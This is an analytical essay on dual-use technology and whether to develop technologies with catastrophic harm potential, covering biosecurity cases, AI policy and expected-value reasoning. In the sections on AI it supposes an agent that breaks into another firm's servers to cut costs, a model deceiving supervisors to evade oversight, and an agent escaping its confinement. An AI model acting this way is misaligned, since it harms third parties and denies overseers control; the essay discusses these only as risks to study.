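# Dual-use technology and whether to develop it when the possible harms range from minor to catastrophic

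## What dual use means and why the severity of harm matters

A technology is dual use when the same capability can be used for both good and harm. Farmers spread ammonium nitrate on their fields, and terrorists have made bombs from it. The processes that produce fuel for nuclear power stations can also produce material for warheads, and some methods of weakening a live virus for a vaccine can also be used to develop biological weapons. Many people now consider artificial intelligence dual use as well. Anyone who develops, funds or regulates such a technology faces a dual-use dilemma, because pursuing the good use makes the harmful use possible or easier.

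The dilemma is mild when the harmful use is minor and rare, but much harder when the possible harms range from nuisance crime to mass death or even human extinction, and informed people disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Should anyone develop such a technology, and on what terms?

### Civilian and military, good and harmful

The term "dual use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military applications. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Markussen, 2025) traces the policy to 1949, when the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and Australia formed a coordinating committee known as CoCom. Its members controlled exports of sensitive goods, technology and research to the Warsaw Pact countries and China, and later to North Korea and Vietnam. CoCom expired soon after the Cold War, and in 1996 it was replaced by the Wassenaar Arrangement,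 which has 42 member states, including Russia. Instead of targeting particular adversaries, Wassenaar's members report exports to any country of the items listed in a manual of some 250 pages. They also control know-how, so teaching a foreign visitor to use a listed instrument may require a licence.

The term seems to be newer than the practice. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the exact term back only to 1993, to a passage about products that have legitimate uses but are also used to make weapons of mass destruction.

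Biologists and ethicists gave the term its other sense, which contrasts good ends with harmful ones. *Dual-use decision making* recounts that in 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to US senators and media figures, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. In 2004 a committee of scientific advisers for the US National Research Council produced *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which warned that the techniques behind modern medicine could also help hostile governments or individuals create a new generation of biological weapons. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* treats this report as a departure because earlier policies had aimed to stop the spread of materials and equipment, whereas the committee located the problem in research itself. Governments can lock up fissile material, but by 2004 even high school students were doing experiments with recombinant DNA. The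 committee thought it futile to expect governments to lock up pathogens and biotechnology when the equipment, expertise and information were available all over the world.

The two senses overlap but are not the same. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) imagine a drug supplier that releases a pathogen in order to sell the cure, which is a harmful use but not a military one. They also point out that an army may study how a pathogen spreads through the air purely to protect people from an attack it expects. When deciding whether to develop a technology, the contrast between good and harmful uses matters more than the one between civilian and military uses, since much of the harm people fear would come from criminals and terrorists.

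### The thing, or the thing and the people around it

If "dual use" means only that someone could misuse a thing, the label fits nearly everything, as the bioethicist Michael Selgelid acknowledges in his introduction to Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). But the possible harms differ in severity. A murderer with a kitchen knife harms one person or a few, and could use a brick instead. A nuclear reactor produces spent fuel, from which a state can extract plutonium for bombs, though this requires a specialised plant and material that others can guard and count.

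Australian scientists trying to make an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice spliced a single gene that helps regulate the immune system into the mousepox virus, and accidentally created a lethal strain. *Dual-use decision making* reports that it killed all the ordinary mice, all the vaccinated ones, and 60 per cent of those with genetic resistance. The same change might produce a smallpox that defeats the vaccine. Miller and Selgelid note that the technique is in standard textbooks and needs no extraordinary equipment. An attacker would still need the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities.

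Someone could misuse all three, but they have little else in common. A single rule for all of them would be either too strict for cutlery or too lenient for the virus.

Overly broad rules can also do harm, as a Norwegian case shows. In December 2019 police arrested a professor who had given four Iranian doctoral candidates access to a scanning electron microscope without an export licence. Such microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s and are common in laboratories, but engineers can also use them to study the aluminium alloys in uranium centrifuges. A district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison. A higher court acquitted him because basic research with knowledge already in the public domain needs no licence. By then the case had lasted four years and ended his academic career. Markussen concludes that policymakers should consider giving up the concept of dual use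 and assessing risks case by case. That may be right for microscopes, but officials would still need a way to distinguish low-risk cases from high-risk ones.

In *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, the philosopher John Forge (2010) argued that classification should depend on people's actual capacity and willingness to misuse an item, not on the mere possibility of misuse. Under his definition, which he restates in Rappert and Selgelid, an item is dual use if its primary purpose is not as a weapon and there is either a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised one. Forge uses "risk" to mean that something harmful might happen and "threat" to mean that somebody intends it. Ammonium nitrate qualifies because terrorists have already adapted it for improvised weapons. The definition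 doesn't specify how high the risk or how great the threat must be, so whether a kitchen knife counts as dual use remains a matter of judgement.

Miller and Selgelid define the dilemma more broadly. For them it arises whenever the same research could do both good and harm, whether or not a weapon is involved, and the harm usually comes from someone other than the original researcher. They then narrow the field by content, starting from seven "experiments of concern" listed by the National Research Council. These would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful drugs, make a pathogen more virulent, make it more transmissible, alter the range of hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The Council wanted such studies to require advance approval from the biosafety committees at some 400 US institutions. In *Concept of Dual Use* (2018), Miller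 preferred a definition that makes severity part of the concept, since the harmful purpose must either involve weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or aim at harm on a large scale.

*Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) distinguishes three positions on what makes something dual use. Determinists locate dual use in the object, intentionalists in the purposes of whoever uses the object, and social contextualists in the relations among those who make, exchange and use it. Hähnel sides with the contextualists but draws on all three positions. He holds that the object must itself lend itself to both good and bad results, and that a user for whom its makers did not intend it must mean to misuse it. His case against relying on the object alone is strong, because export lists are never complete, and officials could end up listing knives and computers if hazard potential were enough for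 inclusion.

Requiring bad intent is less convincing when the item is knowledge. When the mousepox team sent its paper to a journal, it was reasonable to worry that someone might use it to alter smallpox, even without knowing of anyone who planned to, and the paper will remain readable long after its first readers are gone. Forge's "risk" branch suits such cases better because it doesn't require an identified bad actor. Intent matters more for physical goods, where a seller can at least look into the buyer. Dual use therefore seems best defined as a relation between a thing and the people who may get hold of it, now or in the future.

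A technology can be dual-use without posing a dilemma. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, holds that scientists face a dual-use problem only where the risk of undesirable use is high enough to make it unclear whether they may go ahead. A bread knife can be used to hurt someone, but that risk is too low to make it unclear whether people may develop one.

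### Researching, building, publishing and deploying

"Developing" a technology involves several decisions, often made by different people at different times, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. Physicists did the research and realised that fission and the chain reaction might serve both energy production and weapons. Another decision was whether to publish. Forge argues that publishing everything known about the uranium nucleus in 1939 and 1940 would have carried a significant probability of a more vigorous Nazi effort to make a bomb. The US government then decided to build the bomb through the Manhattan Project, at a cost that Forge thinks only a war could have justified. Finally, it decided to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. A person could consistently have supported the research and opposed the bombing, or supported both and still wanted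 the papers kept secret.

These decisions also differ in how easily they can be reconsidered. Research can produce unexpected results, so approving an experiment cannot settle what to do with its findings. A reviewer who read the mousepox proposal beforehand, for example, would have seen a plan for pest control. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* therefore proposed several stages of review, first for experiments and later for their results.

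People can guard or dismantle an object they have built, but publication is almost impossible to reverse. Forge gives the example of fertiliser, where a government can physically contain ammonium nitrate but not the knowledge of how to make it. Deploying a technology exposes the public to it directly, and if the product spreads by itself, as an infectious contraceptive for mice would, its makers may be unable to recall it.

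Responsibility is similarly divided. Selgelid observes that scientists choose what to study, universities set the rules for their laboratories, journals decide what to publish, and governments decide what to fund and who may handle dangerous materials. An argument against one of these steps may not apply to the others. The dispute over the H5N1 bird flu studies, for instance, was largely about publication.

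### How many, how lasting, how likely, how well known

Policymakers reserve the label "dual-use research of concern" for work that could be catastrophic if used maliciously. Dividing harms into catastrophic and ordinary is too coarse for technologies whose possible harms range from a stolen password to human extinction. That span is the technology's severity range. Where a harm falls within it depends on four factors: how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, how likely it is, and how well that likelihood is known.

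Death tolls alone vary enormously. The anthrax letters killed five people. The 1918 influenza virus, which American researchers reconstructed and described in print in 2005, killed between 20 and 100 million. The most severe harm is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

A larger harm is not always harder to reverse. If a failure stops ten million people's payments for a day, banks can repair most of the damage by the end of the week, but a single death is permanent. Extinction differs from every smaller disaster because nobody would be left to repair the damage or learn from it.

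When people speak of risk, they usually mean likelihood, which is easy to confuse with how well that likelihood is known. An insurer who says that one policy in a thousand will lead to a fraudulent claim may have counted a million policies. An expert who gives an engineered pandemic the same one-in-a-thousand chance has no comparable record to count, and an equally qualified colleague may say one in ten or one in a million.

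A calculation shows how much the word "risk" can conceal. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose that a machine kills 100 people every year without fail. A laboratory runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million. A weapon carries a 1 in 80 million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. If each death counts as a loss of one, the expected loss is 100 a year in every case:

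- Machine: 1 × 100 = 100
- Laboratory: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100
- Weapon: 1/80,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 100

"A risk of 100 deaths a year" correctly describes the machine, the laboratory and the weapon, but it leaves out most of what a regulator needs. Inspectors can count the machine's victims and tighten the rules next year. The laboratory has about a 99 per cent chance of going a century without the accident, so its neighbours can learn very little from a clean record. Nobody would be left to learn from the weapon's use, and the figure also excludes everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Whether those people should count is disputed.

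The example is also too simple, because the probabilities are given. If the laboratory's 1 in 10,000 were a guess, and the true chance could be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, the expected loss would be between 10,000 deaths a year and one death every ten years. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes that matter.

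The probability that a dual-use technology will be misused is hard to estimate because it depends largely on what strangers choose to do. To turn the mousepox result into a weapon, somebody would have to obtain smallpox, master the technique and want to start an epidemic, and there is no past record from which to calculate how likely that combination is. Hähnel adds that people may be unaware of what they do not know, especially with emerging technologies, and that control and prevention become less effective as this ignorance grows.

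People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do, and they fall into five groups. The first would develop the technology if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The second would develop it without waiting, because each year of delay means deaths the technology might have prevented. The third would refuse to develop it if the worst outcome is catastrophic, however good the more likely outcomes look. The fourth objects that nobody may impose such a risk on others without their consent. The fifth would proceed only with safeguards that developers must meet before each further step, and would require them to stop if they cannot.

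## How the idea of dual use applies to AI

Whichever of these positions people take on AI, they need some idea of how it could be used harmfully and by whom. Both are harder to specify for AI than for a virus or a reactor, and some researchers doubt that "dual use" is a helpful description of AI.

### What AI shares with earlier technologies

The same pattern-recognition algorithm can find cancer cells for a doctor or military targets for a weapon, to use Hähnel's example. Like the mousepox paper, AI is also information. Anyone who has the file that stores a trained model can copy it for almost nothing, and a company whose model leaks cannot get every copy back. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* cites a 2023 warning by Haruki Ueno that AI, because it is software, is easily leaked onto the internet or stolen there.

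*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) presents biology as the closest precedent for AI. It compares the spread of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text and computer code, with that of synthetic biology, where a registry of standard parts made it easier for amateurs to build biological systems. Its main example is Alpaca, a model that a Stanford group described in 2023 as small, cheap and easy to reproduce. However, the group built Alpaca by adapting a model that Meta had already trained. Copying and adapting a model is cheap, but training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, still takes a data centre full of specialised chips.

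Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature until researchers made them, and that this did not make them less dangerous. This is their answer to the possible objection that AI, unlike pathogens, does not exist in nature.

The comparison with nuclear technology is weaker. A bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can track. Chips are scarce too, but having them doesn't indicate a harmful use, because the same chips can train a model that designs vaccines, a model that writes fraudulent emails, or one model that does both. An inspector can therefore learn something about an owner's plans from finding highly enriched uranium, but very little from finding a data centre.

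AI differs most from earlier dual-use technologies in its range. A scanning electron microscope does one kind of thing, whereas a single language model can explain chemistry homework, draft contracts, write software and give medical advice. Harmful requests can also look like innocent ones. An engineer may ask a model to find security holes in her own company's program, and a criminal may ask for the same help with a program he has stolen. The correct answer is the same in both cases. Only the circumstances make one request dangerous, and the model may have no way to check them.

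This range also makes the benefits hard to assess. A regulator reviewing a new drug knows which disease it treats and can ask how well it works. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that developers do not design generative models for any specific purpose. An established analysis lists 21 types of harm from language models, but their benefits have been hard to quantify. Governments also have less leverage over AI than they had over biology. They enforced much of the review of dangerous biological research by attaching conditions to public grants, but private companies fund most large AI models and do not need the grants.

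### The drug-discovery experiment

The best-known demonstration of dual use in AI involved a much narrower system than a language model. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, to speak about how others might misuse such tools. The company's software normally penalised molecules for toxicity. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues had it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed some 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more poisonous, but the company made none of them.

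The researchers were unsettled by how ordinary the exercise was. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it took a 2015 Mac and less than six hours of machine time, and that Urbina found it no different from the company's usual search for drugs. The software relies on information about what is toxic to people to design safe drugs, so nobody could remove the harmful capability and keep the useful one. The researchers had worked in the field for decades and said that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them. They recommended better ethical training for science students and a hotline for reporting anyone who was designing toxic molecules for nonmedical purposes.

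The experiment shows that designing candidates had become quick and cheap for people who already owned the software and knew how to use it, but not that a novice could have done the same. The toxicity of the new molecules was also only predicted, and some might have been harmless, unstable or impossible to make. Known chemical weapons appeared in the results, which suggests that the software was searching among the right kinds of molecules, but this reveals little about any particular new compound.

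The experiment also did not test the later steps, from making a substance to using it against people. The researchers worried about synthesis because many companies make chemicals to order, in a trade the researchers considered poorly regulated. That concern is reasonable, but it is about the chemicals industry, and the software provides no evidence for it.

### A definition in American law

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It contained a definition of a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, an AI model had to meet five conditions:

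- Its developers trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without people labelling the answers.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

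Only the last condition concerns danger. The others describe any large general-purpose model. In a report on the subject, NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Department of Commerce, treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, though it acknowledged that some foundation models may have no dual-use capabilities.

The definition almost certainly excluded the most frequently cited example of dual-use AI, the drug-discovery software. That software ran on an old desktop computer and had a single purpose. Size is also an unreliable guide to danger, since developers keep making smaller models more capable.

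The order gave three examples of dangerous performance, introduced with "such as" to leave room for others. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

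A final clause provided that a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting the dangerous capabilities. The order therefore classified models by what they could do, which is sensible if people can remove or get round the safeguards. This approach also treats dual use as a property of the model itself, whoever holds it, which is the determinist position that Hähnel rejects. Forge's definition would have required a further judgement about how likely anyone was to misuse the model.

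Weapons and cyber attacks fit the older idea of dual use, in which a person uses a useful thing to do harm. Evasion of human control fits less well because the order doesn't specify who evades control. It might be a fraudster who uses a model to hide his activities from auditors, or the model itself, deceiving the people who are supposed to supervise it. On the second reading, the order covered loss of control, which is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people cannot stop or correct. Such harm can occur without anyone misusing the system.

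President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The order he signed in June 2026, Executive Order 14409, instead uses the term "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order doesn't define this term but directs agencies to do so by 1 August 2026 and to devise a classified test of whether a model's cyber capabilities bring it into the category. On that description, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, and neither would one whose only dangerous capability was deceiving its supervisors. Developers of covered models may volunteer them for a government review of up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners.

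The US government still applies the idea of dual use to AI, though it no longer uses the phrase. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, interprets the 2026 order as treating advanced AI models as potential dual-use tools, much like the lasers and sensors that the Wassenaar Arrangement covers. The EU still uses the term in export law, and Hähnel notes that its 2021 regulation on dual-use items expressly includes software and technology. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, found that the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit in Britain, both recognise risks of this kind, but it found no multilateral agreement on whether advanced AI is a dual-use technology. Customs officers could therefore treat a model as dual use even though it falls outside every category in the law of the country where it was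 built.

### Harm compared with what?

A model may help people do harm and still make little difference, if they could have done the same harm without it. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the technology − expected harm without it

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, makes a rough version of this point about the drug-discovery experiment. He calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world has enough of them already. If an attacker's main difficulty lies in making and handling a poison, a list of 40,000 more hardly helps. Novelty could still matter, because regulators can only put a chemical on a control list once they know of it.

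The second term in the subtraction depends on what one assumes people would otherwise use. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a harmful project, and that a company wants to know how much its new model would help them. The figures below are invented.

| What the attackers already have | Successes without the new model | Successes with it | Marginal increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10 | 50 | 40 |
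| Last year's model | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| An expert's help | 200 | 205 | 5 |

Depending on the baseline, the company could truthfully report that its model multiplies successful attacks by five, increases them by a quarter, or makes almost no difference. The search engine is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has added to the danger. An expert's help is the right baseline for a government weapons programme, which already employs experts, but a strange one for a lone amateur who has nobody to ask.

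Last year's model is a natural baseline for a decision about release, provided that people can still use it. If its developer has withdrawn it and no copies have leaked, the new model should be compared with a search engine instead. Repeated use of last year's model as the baseline also hides gradual change. If four annual releases each added 10 successful attacks, the total could rise from 10 to 50 while every developer called its own contribution modest.

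The choice of baseline affects benefits too. A company may say that its model adds little danger because the information is already on the web. If it also says that the model greatly helps medical researchers, it needs to explain why, since they can use the web too. One explanation may be that a hospital laboratory has equipment and trained staff that an attacker lacks, so the same advice is worth more there. But the company has to make that case, using web search as the baseline for benefits as well as harms.

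Executive Order 14110 used the idea of marginal risk, but not the term, in the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". It didn't specify what other resources the non-experts would have, so two honest evaluators could have tested the same model and disagreed about whether it qualified. By contrast, all of the risk of losing control of capable AI systems is marginal, because that risk wouldn't exist without them.

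### Does the term exclude anything?

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who build text-generating systems. Two respondents doubted that there was any point in asking about dual use. One saw nothing specific to the technology, since people can put any technology to malicious use. The other called it "a ridiculous question" that one might as well ask about matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Only 23 people responded, out of a mailing list of 400 to 500, so the survey can't show how common this view is. The objection is still a serious one, and Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) report a more careful version from Lin, who argued in 2016 that information technology is not dual use in the way that physics, chemistry and biology are, because it has no specific use and does no direct harm in itself.

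van Miltenburg replies that academics hold a privileged position and ought to ask how their work affects society. That is a good reason to think about harm, but it would apply equally to an academic who designed hammers.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis have a better answer. They agree that a kitchen knife should not count, and suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. This excludes hammers and most AI, such as a program that sorts holiday photographs. But the criterion is useful only if one applies it more strictly than they do. They take the seven kinds of biological experiment that worry US advisers and find an equivalent of each for language models. For example, their equivalent of making a population more susceptible to a disease is making society more reliant on AI-generated text. Nearly every popular model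 does that, so by this reading nearly all research on language models would be of concern.

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) grade robotics work by how "misuse-ready" it is, meaning how much skill and effort someone would need to do harm with it. A theoretical paper is less misuse-ready than a finished software package. Someone could misuse an open-source surgical robot, but software for flying drones is more dangerous because attackers can use it directly and on a larger scale. Ukrainian drone makers already use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, to build attack drones. Righetti and Boulanin add that general-purpose models for robots are becoming more misuse-ready, since adapting them takes less engineering.

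The objection therefore holds against the general claim that AI is dual use, which gives a regulator no useful information, but not against the claim that a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing well enough to help a particular kind of person. The general claim can also be used to justify almost any restriction. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones complains that "dual use" often serves as this kind of policy shortcut, or as an accusation that makes researchers reluctant to discuss the risks of their work.

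### Harm from ordinary use

Another objection is that talk of dual use draws attention to people who misuse AI and away from the harm it can do when everyone uses it as its makers intended. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes AI as inherently dual use, but treats misuse as only one of three ways it can do harm. Its example of misuse is a fake recording, released in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He lost, though whether the recording decided the result is still disputed. The second way is through accidents, when the intended use of a system has harmful effects that nobody wanted. The third is structural, as when large amounts of AI-generated material gradually weaken people's trust in public debate, even if most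 of those who produce it mean no harm.

Ordinary use of AI can cause severe harm as well as mild harm. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among the sources of severe harm that developers should look for. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all at once, even without an attacker.

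Some researchers deal with this by widening the term. Van Miltenburg adopts a definition from earlier work on language technology, under which a dual-use problem is any unintended consequence of research that harms people. His respondents so mentioned the energy that models consume and the loss of variety in language when many texts come from a few models. But such a wide definition can also be used to excuse avoidable harm. One respondent raised the treatment of workers who rate models' answers, who get low pay and little support for their mental health. Van Miltenburg refuses to call this dual use, because those who hire the workers could treat them better, and the label would make their choice look like a side effect.

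It seems better to keep the narrow meaning of "dual use", in which someone uses a capability for a harmful purpose, and to give other harms their own names. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, does this by discussing the unreliability of general-purpose models separately from their dual use. The narrow meaning would lead someone to overlook other harms only if they assumed it covered every harm AI can cause.

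An institution can then look for all of them together. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that because AI is difficult to govern, assessment should begin early in the research, with checklists, pre-registration of studies and ethics committees similar to those in medicine. He is concerned with dual use, but a committee reviewing a proposal can as easily ask what will happen if the system works as planned. This approach has limited reach, because although university researchers are used to such committees, a company training a frontier model needn't submit to one unless a law or its own policy requires it. Smaller firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority for them.

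### Harm without a human misuser

Most definitions of dual use assume that someone uses the technology for a purpose. That assumption is harder to apply now that developers sell AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for example by running programs and sending messages. Suppose a firm tells an agent to reduce its computing costs, and the agent breaks into another company's servers and runs the firm's work there for free. The developer built the agent for honest work and the firm wanted a smaller bill, so the break-in happened without either of them misusing the agent.

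Grinbaum and Adomaitis would deny that the agent is to blame, because they think people project agency onto AI systems, which are not moral agents and can't bear responsibility. Hähnel similarly says that a technology cannot commit misuse unless humans allow it to or deliberately use it for bad purposes. They may well be right about blame. But even if a court held the developer entirely responsible, the servers would be no safer, because the agent's behaviour caused the break-in, whether or not we call the system a moral agent.

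Grinbaum and Adomaitis's account of responsibility also has a gap. They think researchers should not answer for everything their systems might ever do, and compare this limited responsibility to that of parents for their children. But a parent's responsibility shrinks because the child grows up and takes it over, which they themselves say an AI system can never do. They propose dividing responsibility among everyone in the chain, from those who choose the training data to the final user. That could work if someone in the chain can notice the problem and stop it, which Williams-Jones treats as the central question about dual use in general. With a fast-acting agent, there may be nobody who can.

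Hähnel tries to extend the concept to such cases by adding "high-order" dual use, which covers indirect, often unintended harm that comes about through the technology itself. His example is language models. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement elsewhere that a user must intend to misuse the technology. Barrett and colleagues avoid this problem by listing high-impact misuse and loss of control as separate sources of severe harm, which is clearer.

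The two dangers still have much in common, because they can draw on the same capabilities. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help a criminal break into a network, and the same skill could help an agent escape the computer its developer meant to confine it to. Testing for that skill therefore helps in assessing both dangers. The remedies overlap less. Checking customers' identities may keep the model away from the criminal, but it does not prevent an agent from causing harm while working for an honest customer.

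## Weighing expected benefits against expected harms

The most familiar way to decide whether to develop a risky technology is to compare its expected benefits with its expected harms. Governments and companies already do this, under names such as cost-benefit analysis, when they choose between power stations or plan mines. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), Douglas describes what the method would involve for dual-use research and asks how much of it survives criticism.

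His example is a scientist deciding whether to find out how a bird flu virus could start spreading through the air between people. Her results would have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. Nobody else will do the research if she doesn't. The expected benefit is 2,500 lives saved and the expected harm is 5,000 lives lost, so she should not do the research. If the chance of an attack were below 2.5 per cent, she should go ahead.

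The method is appealing largely because it counts the benefits lost by refusing a project. A committee that turns this one down gives up the chance of a vaccine, worth 2,500 lives in expectation, even if nobody writes the number down. Written estimates also let other people challenge them. A virologist may think a vaccine less likely than the scientist does, an intelligence officer may think an attack less likely, and both can check whether their correction would change the decision. A committee that relies on intuition has to make the same judgements, but outsiders can't see them.

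Real cases are more complicated, as Douglas acknowledges. An attack might kill ten people or ten million, and the scientist may be able to publish some of her results and withhold the rest. Somebody else may also make the discovery, so the outcome of refusing is uncertain too. In principle, the scientist would still list the possible outcomes of each option, give every combination of outcomes a value and a probability, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

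### When the rarest outcome settles the matter

The method has problems when the possible harms range from minor to catastrophic. Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology would save 5 million lives but also cause one of four levels of harm.

| Deaths caused | Probability | Expected deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 | 0.1% |
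| 10 million | 0.9% | 90,000 | 1.1% |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 8,000,000 | 98.8% |
| All outcomes | 100% | 8,099,900 | 100% |

Expected deaths come to about 8.1 million, more than the 5 million lives saved, so nobody should develop the technology. Yet there is a 99 per cent chance that it would kill at most 100,000 people, far fewer than it would save. Almost all the expected deaths come from the least likely outcome.

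If the chance of that outcome is halved to 0.05 per cent and the difference is added to the mildest one, expected deaths fall to about 4.1 million and the calculation favours development. The verdict changes at a probability of about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,600. Regulators could not determine by experiment whether the true probability is above or below that threshold, because human extinction cannot be observed repeatedly. The probabilities that somebody might be able to measure hardly affect the decision. Even a tenfold error in the chance of 10 million deaths would leave both verdicts unchanged.

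Asking several experts doesn't help much. If three of them put the chance of extinction at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the average is 0.37 per cent. Nine tenths of that comes from the most pessimistic expert, so a regulator who used the average would in effect be following one person's guess.

Expected value can guide choices about how to develop a technology even when it can't settle whether to develop it. Suppose that a safeguard would halve the chance of extinction but reduce the number of lives saved from 5 million to 4.5 million. If developers are going ahead anyway, the safeguard is worth having as long as the original chance of extinction is above 1 in 8,000. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 5,000 disagree about whether to develop the technology without the safeguard, but they should agree that the safeguard is worth having.

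### What Douglas keeps

Douglas discusses six criticisms of the method and partly accepts each. One is that no single scale may capture everything that matters. A count of lives leaves out illness. Quality-adjusted life-years, which health economists use to combine length of life with health, include illness but leave out the privacy people would lose if governments tightened security after an attack. Douglas would calculate with the best available scale and treat the result as an imperfect indicator that other considerations can override.

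He responds in the same way to the difficulty of estimating probabilities, or even of knowing which outcomes are possible. The psychologist Michael Smithson devotes a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid to unknowns in dual-use dilemmas. Outcomes that nobody has thought of are a particular problem because omitting one has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. A calculation made before the mousepox project, for example, would probably have left out the lethal virus. Treating the result as an indicator doesn't correct such an omission.

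Calculations also take time and expertise, and people do them badly. They tend to exaggerate dangers they have recently experienced and to underrate harm that affects very large numbers of people. Douglas replies that a standard can be right for judging decisions even if people don't use it to make them. Expected value might still be the right standard even if scientists did better by following a simple rule, such as pursuing their research unless a regulation forbids it, while an expert committee worked through the hard cases. If people consistently underestimate the chance of extreme disasters, the committee could give those outcomes extra weight.

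Two of the criticisms concern the standard itself. Suppose publishing a finding has a 50 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value is zero, the same as for not publishing, but many people would prefer not to gamble. Many also think it matters whether a scientist causes a harm herself or only makes it possible for a terrorist to cause it. Douglas leaves both criticisms unresolved but keeps expected value as a default, since everyone should agree that the possible outcomes, their likelihood and how good or bad they would be all matter. Anyone who wants to add a further consideration should explain why it counts and how much.

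That division of labour is reasonable for the bird flu project, where the stakes are limited and the rough estimates can at least be debated. It helps less with the four-outcome technology, because the default itself reverses between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The table includes only people alive now. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and those lives count equally, then a chance of extinction of about 1 in 22,000 is enough to rule out the technology, down from 1 in 1,600. With 100 trillion future lives, about 1 in 20 million is enough.

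Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of something sufficiently valuable above a guarantee of something modestly good. In a *Summary* of work on fanaticism, Harris imagines a donor with £1,500. One charity would spend the money on mosquito nets and probably save a life. Another hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. If success would be valuable enough, the second project has the higher expected value, and a fanatical theory recommends it over the nets.

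Fanaticism can favour developing a technology as well as avoiding it. An opponent can point to a tiny chance that the technology will destroy a vast future, but a supporter can reply that it has a tiny chance of saving that future by preventing some other catastrophe. The decision then depends on which probability is larger, and nobody can tell.

The obvious remedy of ignoring probabilities below some limit creates problems of its own. If a government disregarded any risk of catastrophe smaller than one in a million, it could approve 10,000 projects that each carried a risk of one in 2 million, for a combined risk of about 0.5 per cent. It would also have to treat a project just above the limit quite differently from an almost identical one just below it.

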